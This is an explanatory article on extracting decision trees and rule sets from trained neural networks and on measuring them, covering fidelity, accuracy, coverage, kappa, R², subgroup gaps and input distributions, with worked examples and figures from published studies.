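# Measuring fidelity, coverage and comprehensibility of rules and trees extracted from neural networks

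## What is extracted from a network, and what there is to measure

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may classify a patient as diseased or healthy, or a stretch of DNA as coding or not coding for a protein. A neural network is a classifier built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs match the known labels of a set of examples.

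A trained neural network often predicts well but is hard to understand. Craven's (1996) thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, lists the obstacles to understanding one. A typical network has hundreds or thousands of parameters, and the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others. The hidden units, which lie between input and output, seldom individually correspond to anything a specialist would recognise.

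Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to restate trained networks in a form people can read, which is called rule extraction. They build a surrogate (a decision tree, rule list or rule set) to reproduce the network's outputs.

### Trees, rule lists and rule sets

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. An input starts at the root, follows the branch that matches each test's outcome, and ends at a leaf, which carries a class. Craven's made-up tree for heart disease has the resting electrocardiogram at the root and tests such as "cholesterol above 200" further down. The tests along each path from root to leaf form an if-then rule, so a tree with eight leaves is equivalent to eight rules, no two of which apply to the same input.

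In a rule list, the first rule whose conditions hold decides the class, so the third rule applies only to inputs that meet its conditions and match neither of the first two rules. A default rule at the end covers every input that no other rule matches. In an unordered rule set, a reader can interpret each rule by itself, but two rules may apply to the same input and disagree, or none may apply. The set therefore needs a way to settle conflicts as well as a default.

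One of Craven's examples is small enough to convert by hand. Five true-or-false inputs, x1 to x5, feed a single output unit through the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the output is yes when the weights of the true inputs sum to more than 9. Three rules describe it completely, with "no" as the default:

- yes if x1 and x2 and x3
- yes if x1 and x2 and not x5
- yes if x1 and x3 and not x5

To check the second rule, we add 6 and 4 to get 10. With x5 false, no other input can lower the sum. The condition on x5 is necessary because without it the sum could fall to 6. The three rules can be combined into one that requires x1 and at least two of {x2, x3, not x5}. Conditions of this form, "at least m of these n", are common in the field because one line can replace many lines of plain "and" rules.

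Trees are extracted from networks, rather than grown straight from data with standard algorithms, because networks predict better on some problems. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) reports that, on a set of 303 heart-disease records, networks were 84.5% accurate and trees grown from the same data by the standard C4.5 algorithm were 71.0% accurate. With a readable version of the network, users can check how it reaches decisions before they rely on it, and scientists may find a relationship they had missed.

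Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, distinguishes extracting rules *using* a network, to get an accurate and readable classifier, from extracting rules *for* the network, to understand how it behaves. In the first case, the network may be discarded afterwards. A surrogate should be scored differently for each purpose.

### Reading the weights or querying the network

The hand check above worked from the weights, and methods that do this systematically are called decompositional. They turn each hidden and output unit into rules, then chain the rules together from input to output. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe the basic procedure, which they call Subset. It assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off, and it searches for sets of incoming links whose weights are enough to switch the unit on regardless of what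 the other links carry. The number of sets to search doubles with every added link, so every practical version limits the search. Towell and Shavlik capped the number of rules per unit and still ended up with about 300 rules in each of their two real-world problems.

Their own method, MofN, reduces the work by clustering links of similar weight, giving every link in a cluster the cluster's average weight, and deleting clusters that never affect the outcome. It then retrains the biases and writes one rule per unit. The method suits the networks they had in mind, whose starting weights came from a set of rules. Craven objects that hidden units in ordinary networks often take intermediate values, which violates the assumption that each unit is either on or off.

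Pedagogical methods do not examine the network's weights. They feed inputs to the network, record the classes it outputs, and fit a surrogate to these records. The classifier need not be a neural network, and Craven applied such a method to ensembles of twenty networks in his thesis. These methods do not guarantee that the surrogate matches the network on untested inputs.

The two families are not cleanly separated. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, tests a proposed rule by passing ranges of values through the layers, which requires the weights, but Zhou classes the method as pedagogical because its rules run directly from inputs to outputs. Eclectic methods form a mixed class that uses knowledge of the network's internals to assist an ordinary rule learner. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods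 from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers across all these families and found most of the methods suited to shallow networks, those with few layers.

A surrogate can either approximate the network or rewrite it exactly, so that it computes the same function on every input. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents an exact method that produces a rule list. The full list always agrees with the network by construction, while a shorter list made from a subset of its rules agrees less often but is easier to read. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) presents an exact conversion to decision trees, whose tests may combine several inputs in one inequality.

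Most methods deliberately approximate the network. Towell and Shavlik observe that extracted rules will both miss cases and add false ones unless they copy the network, mainly because many small weights, each too weak to be included in a rule, add up. Craven assumes that a tree modelling a network completely will often be too complex to understand. A tree that tests one numerical input at a time cannot exactly reproduce a boundary between classes that runs at a slant to the input axes.

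### Trepan

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, Trepan, is the standard example of a pedagogical method that approximates the network. It treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem, except that the network can supply the correct label for any input, because the target is the network's own behaviour.

Trepan begins by replacing the true labels of the training examples with the network's classifications. It then grows a tree from a single leaf. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm has less data to work with as it goes deeper, since each split divides the examples again. Trepan therefore generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to the current node and has the network classify them. In the 1996 experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each split.

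The new inputs are meant to resemble the data, so Trepan estimates each feature's distribution in the training set and draws each feature separately from its own. This ignores dependencies between features, so if two features always rise and fall together in the data, Trepan will still generate inputs in which one is high and the other low. In the thesis, Craven describes a partial remedy, which is to re-estimate the distributions at lower nodes when the examples there differ significantly from those above.

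Most tree algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. Trepan grows its tree best-first, always expanding the node n with the largest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)).

Here reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that reach node n, and fidelity(n) is the estimated fraction of those inputs on which the current tree agrees with the network. If 40% of inputs reach one leaf, with 90% agreement, its score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A second leaf that 10% of inputs reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it is expanded first. The score is the leaf's contribution to the tree's total disagreement with the network, and therefore the most that replacing the leaf with a perfect subtree could add to the tree's overall fidelity.

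To split a node, Trepan finds the single-feature test that best separates the classes, then tries to improve it by adding conditions to form an m-of-n test. It leaves a node as a leaf if, almost certainly, nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class. With the settings of the 1996 paper, the formula in Craven's thesis requires about 52 inputs in a row with the same classification. Trepan also stops when the whole tree reaches a size limit, which the user sets to keep the tree readable. Craven and Shavlik chose 15 internal nodes, the size of a full binary tree of depth four. Within this limit, their trees agreed with the networks on between 86% and 96% of test examples in four domains.

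When a tree is grown best-first, stopping at any point leaves a smaller tree that already contains the most useful splits found so far. One run therefore produces a sequence of surrogates, from small, crude trees to larger ones that match the network more closely.

### The criteria of 1995

The usual list of things to measure comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*. It has four entries, which Zhou defines as follows:

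- Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same class.
- Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the rules give the true class.
- Consistency holds if rules extracted after different training sessions classify test inputs alike.
- Comprehensibility is a count of the rules and of the conditions in each rule.

Zhou shows that fidelity and accuracy can conflict, although many papers report both as things to maximise. When the network gets a test input wrong, a surrogate loses accuracy if it copies the mistake and fidelity if it corrects it. For anyone studying the network, the correction is a defect, because the surrogate no longer describes what the network does. Zhou would therefore drop accuracy as a criterion when the aim is to understand the network, and drop fidelity when the aim is a good classifier.

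The one-line definition of fidelity leaves the distribution of inputs implicit. For a network N and a surrogate S, fidelity is the probability that S(x) = N(x) when x is drawn from a particular distribution, called the evaluation distribution. "Test inputs" normally means held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Inputs from another source can give a different fidelity for the same network and surrogate.

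The fourth entry measures size. Craven and Shavlik concede that the comprehensibility of a tree is "problematic to measure" and count nodes and symbols instead. Comprehensibility ought to mean how well people can use a surrogate to answer questions, and experiments are needed to show whether a count predicts that.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues also include completeness, which others call coverage. It is the share of inputs that satisfy the conditions of a rule, or of at least one rule in a set. It is paired with rule precision, the share of the covered inputs on which the network gives the rule's output. In the five-input example there are 32 possible inputs. Each of the three rules covers 4 of them and is correct on all 4. Because the rules overlap, together they cover only 8 inputs, and the default applies to the other 24. Coverage is hardly an issue for a tree, since every input ends at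 some leaf.

### A network with two inputs

Each of these scores can be worked by hand on a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units of the type called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which pass a positive sum on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The network says yes when

max(0, x1 − 0.5) + max(0, x2 − 0.5) > 0.2

and no otherwise. At x1 = x2 = 0.65 each unit contributes 0.15, the total is 0.3, and the output is yes. At x1 = 0.65 and x2 = 0.3 the second unit contributes nothing, the total is 0.15, and the output is no.

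In the data, x1 always equals x2, as happens when two columns of a table record the same quantity, and their shared value is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The data therefore lie on the diagonal of the unit square, but the network produces an output at every point in the square.

We will compare the network with three surrogates. Surrogate A is a single split that outputs yes if x1 exceeds 0.6 and no otherwise. Surrogate B is a tree with three leaves. It outputs yes if x1 exceeds 0.7; if not, it outputs yes if x2 exceeds 0.7 and no otherwise. Surrogate C is an exact rewriting of the network. It splits first on whether x1 exceeds 0.5 and then on whether x2 does, which determines whether each hidden unit is on or off. The network's sum is then a linear expression, and one more comparison gives the output.

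| Region | Network's sum | Surrogate C's final test |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.5 | 0 | none: always no |
| x1 > 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.5 | x1 − 0.5 | yes if x1 > 0.7 |
| x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 > 0.5 | x2 − 0.5 | yes if x2 > 0.7 |
| x1 > 0.5, x2 > 0.5 | x1 + x2 − 1 | yes if x1 + x2 > 1.2 |

The test in the last row combines both inputs. Its boundary is a slanted line across the upper right quarter of the square, and a tree restricted to one input per test could only approximate that line in steps.

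## Fidelity on the network's own kind of data

Most published fidelity figures are averages over the distribution that the network's training examples came from. Researchers estimate this fidelity, P(S(x) = N(x)), as the share of held-out examples on which the surrogate S and the network N agree. Craven and Shavlik calculated Trepan's fidelity this way, on the same test examples they used to measure accuracy.

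The test examples have to be new to both the surrogate and the network. An extraction method can overfit the network's outputs on the training set, just as an ordinary learner can overfit noisy labels. In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) saw test fidelity rise and then fall on most of their data sets as they gave the tree-growing algorithm more features to choose from. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) split each data set into four parts: 50% to train the network, 30% to fit the surrogate, 10% to tune the surrogate and 10% for the final scores.

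Test inputs for fidelity do not need true labels, because the network's output is the reference answer. A hospital with 500 diagnosed patients and 50,000 undiagnosed ones from the same population can measure a surrogate's accuracy only on the 500, but it can measure the surrogate's fidelity on all 50,500.

In the two-input example, the data lie on the diagonal, where both inputs equal t. The network's sum there is 2 × max(0, t − 0.5), which exceeds 0.2 exactly when t exceeds 0.6. Surrogate A has the same cutoff, so it scores 100%, as does the exact rewriting C. Surrogate B outputs yes only above 0.7, so it disagrees with the network between 0.6 and 0.7 and scores 90%. A surrogate that always outputs no agrees with the network whenever t is at most 0.6, so it scores 60% without describing anything about the network.

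### Baselines and corrections for unequal classes

The natural baseline for fidelity is the score of the best constant output, which rises as the classes become more unequal. Ramon and colleagues extracted trees of depth five or less from classifiers with up to 190,991 input features. The classifiers were logistic regressions, which turn a single weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, but fidelity works the same way for them as for neural networks. One classifier identified posts about atheism, which made up about 4% of a collection of news posts. The extracted rules had a fidelity of 96.4%, while always answering no would give about 95.8%. For a classifier that predicted which Flickr pictures would be popular, the rules scored 63.2%, while always answering no would give about 63.1%. On a set of film-viewing records, rules built from expert-made film categories scored 71.5%, slightly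 below the 71.7% for the best constant output.

F1 is one correction. It treats the network's outputs as the truth and combines two shares. Precision is the share of the surrogate's yes outputs that the network also classes as yes, and recall is the share of the network's yes outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 ignores inputs that the network and the surrogate both classify as negative, so a surrogate cannot raise its F1 by matching the network on the common negative class. The atheism rules had an F1 of 32.7% and the Flickr rules 0.8%, which means the Flickr rules almost never predicted a popular picture. When Ramon and colleagues replaced individual features with 30 groups of related features, fidelity on the Flickr data rose by 20 points and F1 by 77.

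Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Their networks used clinical notes to identify patients with sepsis, who made up about one in ten. A rule learner given only the notes and the network's outputs reached a macro F1 of 61.7% with 825 rules. It reached 97.9% with 16 rules when it was also given information about which phrases most influenced the network.

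Fidelity per class is simpler and often more informative. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes two versions, one grouping inputs by the network's output and the other by their true class. The first shows which of the network's answers the surrogate reproduces, while the second shows, for example, how well the surrogate matches the network on patients who are really ill.

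Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance. If E is the agreement expected from two unrelated classifiers that output each class as often as the network and the surrogate do, then

κ = (fidelity − E) / (1 − E).

The network in the example outputs yes on 40% of the data, and surrogate B does so on 30%. E is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54, and B's kappa is 0.36/0.46, or 0.78. A constant surrogate always has a kappa of zero.

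| Surrogate | Fidelity | F1 for "yes" | Fidelity where the network outputs yes | Fidelity where it outputs no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| B | 90% | 86% | 75% | 100% | 0.78 |
| Always no | 60% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa using a classifier that copies another's answer with probability p and otherwise answers at random. If the two classifiers output each class at the same rate, kappa equals p. Otherwise, kappa is p multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. For surrogate B the factor is 0.48/0.46, which gives p = 0.75. Judged by agreement alone, B is indistinguishable from a classifier that copies the network three times out of four and answers no the rest of the time. Kappa cannot be high when the class frequencies differ greatly,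 so a low value may mean that the surrogate outputs yes too rarely rather than that it outputs yes for the wrong inputs.

### Scores instead of classes

Many networks output a number or a probability, and class agreement does not measure how close the surrogate's output is to the network's. If the network gives a patient a 95% chance of disease and the surrogate gives 55%, both classify the patient as diseased, so they count as fully agreeing on that patient.

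*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) studies distillation, which trains one network (the student) to copy another (the teacher), and reports the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence alongside class agreement. For one input, the divergence is the sum over the classes of p × ln(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for the class and q is the student's. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. For the patient above, it is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.55) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.45), or about 0.41. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an average loss of this kind, so a lower fidelity in that paper means a better surrogate.

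For numerical outputs, the usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between surrogate and network to the variance of the network's outputs. A constant equal to the network's average output scores 0, so R² already includes a baseline. In the example, the straight line that best fits the network's sum on the data is t − 0.25, with an R² of 0.80. Applying the network's cutoff of 0.2 to this line gives yes for every t above 0.45, which results in a fidelity of 85%. R² counts all errors, including those too far from the cutoff to change a decision.

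Current work on clinical models still uses R². *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) compares surrogates written by a language model with an analyst's surrogate. It scores both on log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of an event to the probability of no event. The language model's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 and a mean absolute error of 0.126, compared with 0.959 and 0.186 for the analyst's. For a patient whose risk the audited model puts at 50%, errors of that size would move the estimate by about 3 and 5 percentage points respectively.

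### Fidelity by subgroup

A surrogate with high average fidelity can also describe the network poorly for a particular group of people. Balagopalan and colleagues define two measures of this gap. The first is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the group where it is lowest. The second is the average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups.

They measured both gaps for small decision trees and another type of surrogate on four data sets. The largest gaps for trees appeared on the records of 20,427 law students, where the network predicted who would pass the bar exam. Among five racial groups, the one with the lowest fidelity was 11.5 points below the average, and the average difference between two groups was 7.4 points. On the other three data sets, on income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, the lowest group was only about 1 point below the average. The law-school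 figure has a wide margin of error because the test set had about 2,000 students. The lowest of five groups would also fall below the average by chance even if the surrogate were equally faithful for all five.

Balancing the groups in the surrogate's training data did not reliably close the gaps. Retraining the law-school network to treat the groups more alike cut the average difference in class agreement from 7.4 points to 0.8. However, the gap in AUROC, which Balagopalan and colleagues also used to measure fidelity, rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. AUROC here is the probability that the surrogate ranks a random input that the network classes as yes above a random one that it classes as no.

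A surrogate can have equal fidelity in every group and still misrepresent the network's fairness. Suppose the network outputs yes for 60% of one group and 40% of another. A surrogate that changes 10% of the first group from yes to no, and 10% of the second from no to yes, has 90% fidelity in both groups, but it outputs yes for half of each, so it shows none of the network's 20-point disparity. The signed average error, which is the surrogate's rate of yes outputs minus the network's, detects this. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two groups' signed errors equals the difference between the surrogate's disparity and the network's.

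### How accuracy limits fidelity

Two good classifiers will agree on most inputs because both are usually right, even if one was not built to imitate the other. Suppose there are two classes, the network has accuracy a, and the surrogate has accuracy b. Let r be the share of inputs on which both are right. Then both are wrong on a share 1 − a − b + r. With two classes, two wrong answers are the same answer, so

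fidelity = 1 − a − b + 2r.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares language models before and after compression, notes that r cannot exceed the smaller of a and b or fall below the larger of a + b − 1 and zero. Fidelity therefore lies between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. If the two make their errors independently, r = ab and fidelity is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this value as a benchmark for comparing the errors of people and image-recognition networks. With more than two classes, the upper limit still holds, but two wrong answers may differ, so fidelity can fall below the benchmark even when errors are independent.

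Craven and Shavlik report a, b and fidelity for all four of their domains. The other columns follow from the formulas.

| Domain | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Possible fidelity | Fidelity if errors were independent | Observed fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 66.3–97.3% | 71.9% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 78.2–97.0% | 80.5% | 85.7% |
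| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 91.4% | 85.5–97.3% | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| Voting records | 92.2% | 90.8% | 83.0–98.6% | 84.4% | 95.9% |

The observed figures are similar, but on the heart data the tree's figure is 79% of the way from the independent benchmark to 100%, and on the promoters only 27%. This proportion is Cohen's kappa again, calculated on whether each answer is right or wrong instead of on the classes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the maximum of this kappa as (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), where d is the difference between the two accuracies, so accuracies ten points apart limit it to 0.80.

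Independence is an easy benchmark to beat, because some inputs are hard for every classifier. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks of different designs shared far more errors than independence predicts, and more than pairs of people did. A surrogate could therefore beat the benchmark without reflecting anything particular to its network. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* uses a stricter control, which is to train a second student on the outputs of an unrelated teacher and measure its agreement with the first teacher. If it agrees about as often as the first student does, the first student's agreement with its teacher comes from both being accurate. Craven and Shavlik could have used the C4.5 trees, grown straight from the data, as a similar control, but they do not report how often those trees agreed with the networks. The comparison would have been especially useful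 for the promoters, where Trepan is only five points above independence.

The limits can also reveal errors in published tables. For one set of rules describing users of a dating site, Ramon and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.63% and a fidelity of 93.12%, while the classifier has an accuracy of 82.71%. Because the two accuracies differ by 16.92 points, fidelity can be at most 83.08%, even if the figures are averages over several rounds of testing. Either one of the three figures is wrong or they come from different test examples. Ramon and colleagues rely on the same accuracy figures to conclude that simple rules beat the classifier on these data.

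### What a finite sample proves

For a fidelity F measured on n independent inputs, the standard error is √(F(1 − F)/n), and a rough 95% interval is F plus or minus two standard errors. For Trepan, this gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points on the 303 heart-disease records, 3.2 on the 468 promoter examples and 0.4 on the 20,000 protein-coding examples.

These margins apply to an average over several trees. In the heart domain, Craven and Shavlik divided the records into ten parts, trained a network on nine of them, extracted a tree, tested the tree on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. Each tree was therefore tested on only about 30 patients. The margin for a single tree, based only on its own test result, is nearly 9 points.

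The formula fails when the sample contains no disagreements, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true rate of disagreement is d, the chance that n independent inputs all agree is (1 − d)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once d exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Perfect agreement on n inputs therefore gives 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 3/n. This limit is 1% for 300 inputs and 0.1% for 3,000. Surrogate B, which disagrees with the network on a tenth of the data, would still match it on all 30 inputs of a 30-input test about 4% of the time.

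The limit applies to the distribution as a whole and is looser for subgroups. If 20 of the 300 inputs belong to some subgroup, a perfect score rules out only disagreement rates above about 14% for that subgroup. Surrogates A and C differ only on inputs away from the data, so sampling from the diagonal cannot distinguish them, however large the sample.

Kappa and R² have no equally simple formula for a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws n examples at random from the original n test examples, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. In their simulations, the interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide at 400 examples, so a measured kappa of 0.5 is compatible with a true value of 0.4 or 0.6.

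The interval also depends on what the researcher resamples. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, the advantage of 0.017 in R² has an interval of 0.016 to 0.018. Resampling whole clinical models widens the interval to 0.012 to 0.022. The wider interval is the relevant one for judging how the method would do on another model.

### Zhou's dilemma

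By the formulas above, a surrogate can be more accurate than its network only if it gives up some fidelity. Zhou identified this conflict and encountered it in his own experiment, where one configuration of an extraction algorithm gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy and another gave the reverse. A surrogate with perfect fidelity makes the same errors as the network and so has the same accuracy, while a surrogate with perfect accuracy has a fidelity equal to the network's accuracy.

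The two scores conflict only on inputs the network gets wrong; on all others, the same answer raises both. We can use the formula for fidelity to work out how much the conflict affected Trepan, since the share of inputs on which the network and the tree are both wrong is (fidelity − a − b + 1)/2.

| Domain | Both wrong | Only the network wrong | Only the tree wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13.90% | 1.60% | 4.30% |
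| Promoters | 3.75% | 5.65% | 8.65% |
| Protein coding | 3.45% | 2.45% | 5.15% |
| Voting records | 6.45% | 1.35% | 2.75% |

The tree trades fidelity for accuracy only in the middle column. In the last column it loses both, and that column is larger in every domain. The promoter tree disagreed with its network on 14.3% of inputs, and matching the network on 60% of those would have improved both scores. The dilemma between fidelity and accuracy limits a surrogate in practice only after most of these errors have been eliminated.

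The sepsis rules of Sushil and colleagues illustrate Zhou's advice to put fidelity first when extracting rules *for* a network. The network had an F1 of only 0.41 on patients with sepsis, but the rules matched its outputs with a macro F1 of 0.979. They showed that the network relied heavily on explicit mentions of sepsis in the notes. Rules adjusted to predict sepsis more accurately might have hidden this weakness, which the developers could correct by removing those mentions before retraining.

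Imitating a network can still be a useful training method even if fidelity is dropped as a score for extraction *using* networks, as Zhou also advises. Trepan's trees, which learned from the networks' outputs, were more accurate than C4.5's in all four domains, by 1.1 to 10.8 points, though the difference on the promoters was not statistically significant.

### High fidelity without the network's advantage

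If fidelity is F, the surrogate's accuracy can be at most 1 − F below the network's. Fidelity therefore guarantees that the surrogate beats a simpler rival only if the disagreement is smaller than the network's lead in accuracy over that rival. On the heart data, Trepan disagreed with the network on 5.9% of inputs, and the network was 13.5 points more accurate than C4.5, so Trepan's tree was certain to beat C4.5. Trepan also beat C4.5 on the voting records, but its fidelity did not guarantee this, because the disagreement was 4.1% and the network's lead was only 3.0 points.

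Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studies the same problem for networks that predict numbers. He trains a network, fits a linear surrogate to its outputs, and calls the R² between the two the linearity score. He then compares the network and the surrogate with a baseline, a linear model fitted directly to the true values. On an artificial curve, y = x sin(x) plus noise, the network's R² against the true values was 0.98. The baseline and the surrogate both had an R² near zero against the true values, and the linearity score was also near zero, as expected for a function with no linear trend.

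On a data set of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, which most readers would call high fidelity. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the baseline 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67. The surrogate therefore lost the network's entire 0.09 advantage over the baseline and did worse than the baseline itself. The 8% of variance in the network's predictions that the surrogate failed to reproduce was enough to contain that advantage.

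A fidelity score of 0.92 constrains the surrogate's accuracy only loosely. With the variance of the true costs set to 1, the network's root-mean-square error is √0.13, or 0.36. If the network's outputs vary about as much as the true costs, the root-mean-square difference between the surrogate and the network is √0.08, or 0.28. The surrogate's own error can then lie anywhere between the difference of these two numbers and their sum, which puts its R² between about 0.59 and 0.99.

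The surrogate and the baseline are both linear, so the surrogate's lower score needs a further explanation. The least-squares line through the network's outputs differs from the line through the true values only by whatever linear pattern the network's errors contain. If both fits were exact and used the same data, a fall from 0.78 to 0.67 would mean that such a pattern made up 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained, and that the network was therefore badly trained. Otherwise, the two fits, or the samples behind them, were not comparable. Eshbaugh argues that the network's gains lie in components the surrogate misses, which accounts for the fall from 0.87 to 0.78 but not for the further fall to 0.67.

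For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation (2025)* likewise finds only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between how closely student models agree with their teachers and how well the students perform.

In the last experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income range. Within that range, the linearity score was about 0.65, and the surrogate's typical error was 0.20 larger than the network's 0.52. For the 10% of homes with the highest incomes, the score was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's error was 0.09 smaller than the network's. For the 10% with the lowest incomes, the score dropped to 0.29.

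## Fidelity on inputs unlike the data

Eshbaugh's surrogate had lower fidelity on the poorest homes, although neither the surrogate nor the network had changed. Some of the drop may come from R², which divides the surrogate's squared error by the variance of the network's outputs. If the network predicts similar prices for all the poorest homes, small errors are enough to lower the score. Class agreement doesn't divide by this variance, but it too is defined only for a specified distribution of inputs.

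### From the diagonal to the whole square

So far, the inputs to the two-input network have all been on the diagonal, where x1 equals x2. Suppose we spread them evenly over the unit square instead. Fidelity is then the area of the part of the square where the surrogate and the network give the same output.

Surrogate B outputs yes if x1 or x2 exceeds 0.7. The network also outputs yes in those cases, because one hidden unit contributes more than 0.2 and the other cannot subtract anything. B can therefore differ from the network only where both inputs are at most 0.7. There the network outputs yes if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.2, which is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.7), (0.7, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7). Its two short sides are 0.2 long, so its area is 0.02 and B's fidelity is 98%.

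Surrogate A outputs yes if x1 exceeds 0.6. It makes errors in both directions:

- For x1 between 0.6 and 0.7, A outputs yes, but the network outputs no unless x2 exceeds 1.2 − x1. This limit falls from 0.6 to 0.5 across the strip and averages 0.55, so the area of disagreement is 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055.
- For x1 up to 0.6, A outputs no, but the network outputs yes if x2 is large enough. Where x1 is at most 0.5, x2 must exceed 0.7, which gives an area of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Between 0.5 and 0.6, x2 must exceed 1.2 − x1, which adds 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035. The total is 0.185.

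Surrogate A is therefore wrong on 0.055 + 0.185 = 0.24 of the square. Surrogate C computes the same function as the network, so no choice of inputs can lower its score.

| Surrogate | Fidelity on the diagonal | Fidelity on the whole square |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 76% |
| B | 90% | 98% |
| C | 100% | 100% |
| Always no | 60% | 47% |

The ranking of A and B has reversed. A ignores x2, which the network uses, but this causes no errors on the diagonal because x1 determines x2 there. The triangle where B makes errors is small, but it contains a tenth of the data.

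If a share w of the inputs comes from the whole square and the rest from the diagonal, A's fidelity is 100 − 24w percent and B's is 90 + 8w percent. The two are equal at w = 0.31, so A is the better choice for someone who expects fewer than about three inputs in ten to break the pattern x1 = x2, and B for someone who expects more.

Fidelity measured on one distribution limits how low fidelity can fall on another only if the two overlap enough. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common, the rate of disagreement can grow at most k-fold. Suppose a tree disagrees with its network on 2% of one hospital's patients. At a second hospital, where no type of patient is more than three times as common, it will disagree on at most 6%. There is no such limit for A, because the square contains inputs that never occur on the diagonal.

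### What each choice of inputs measures

Fidelity on held-out data measures how often the surrogate matches the network in its present use. The other common choices of test inputs are unlike the data in different ways.

**Perturbed data** are real inputs with some features changed slightly. Suppose we leave x1 alone and shift x2 by d, stopping at the edge of the square. For shifts of up to 0.2 in either direction, the network's cutoff on x1 moves from 0.6 to 0.6 − d/2, while A's stays at 0.6. A's fidelity is therefore 1 − |d|/2. B's is 0.9 + |d|/2, so a shift of 0.1 brings both to 95%.

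**Independent draws** take each feature from its own distribution in the data. This keeps each feature's range and typical values but breaks the correlations between features. Trepan generates its queries this way, and they make up much of what it learns from. Craven and Shavlik had only about 273 real patients for training a heart-disease tree, so most of the 1,000 or more inputs used to choose its first split were artificial, although the test patients were real. In the two-input example, each feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so independent draws cover the square evenly. A learner choosing between A and B on such draws would choose B, even though A does better on the test data.

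Fidelity on uniform draws estimates the share of the input space on which the surrogate and the network agree. With many features, hardly any of this space resembles the data. Suppose a table has ten pairs of columns, all scaled from 0 to 1, and the two values in each pair never differ by more than 0.05. A uniform draw stays within that limit for one pair with probability 0.0975, and for all ten pairs about once in 13 billion draws. Uniform fidelity on this table therefore measures agreement almost entirely on inputs unlike the data.

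**Shifted data** are real inputs from another place or period. Suppose a second clinic leaves the second column blank and its software stores a zero. The network then outputs yes only if x1 exceeds 0.7. B does the same, but A disagrees with the network when x1 is between 0.6 and 0.7.

| Inputs | What the score measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Agreement in present use | 100% | 90% |
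| Data with x2 shifted by 0.1 | Agreement after a small change to one feature | 95% | 95% |
| Independent draws | Agreement when features no longer vary together | 76% | 98% |
| Uniform draws | Share of the input space with agreement | 76% | 98% |
| Data with x2 stored as zero | Agreement in one particular new setting | 90% | 100% |

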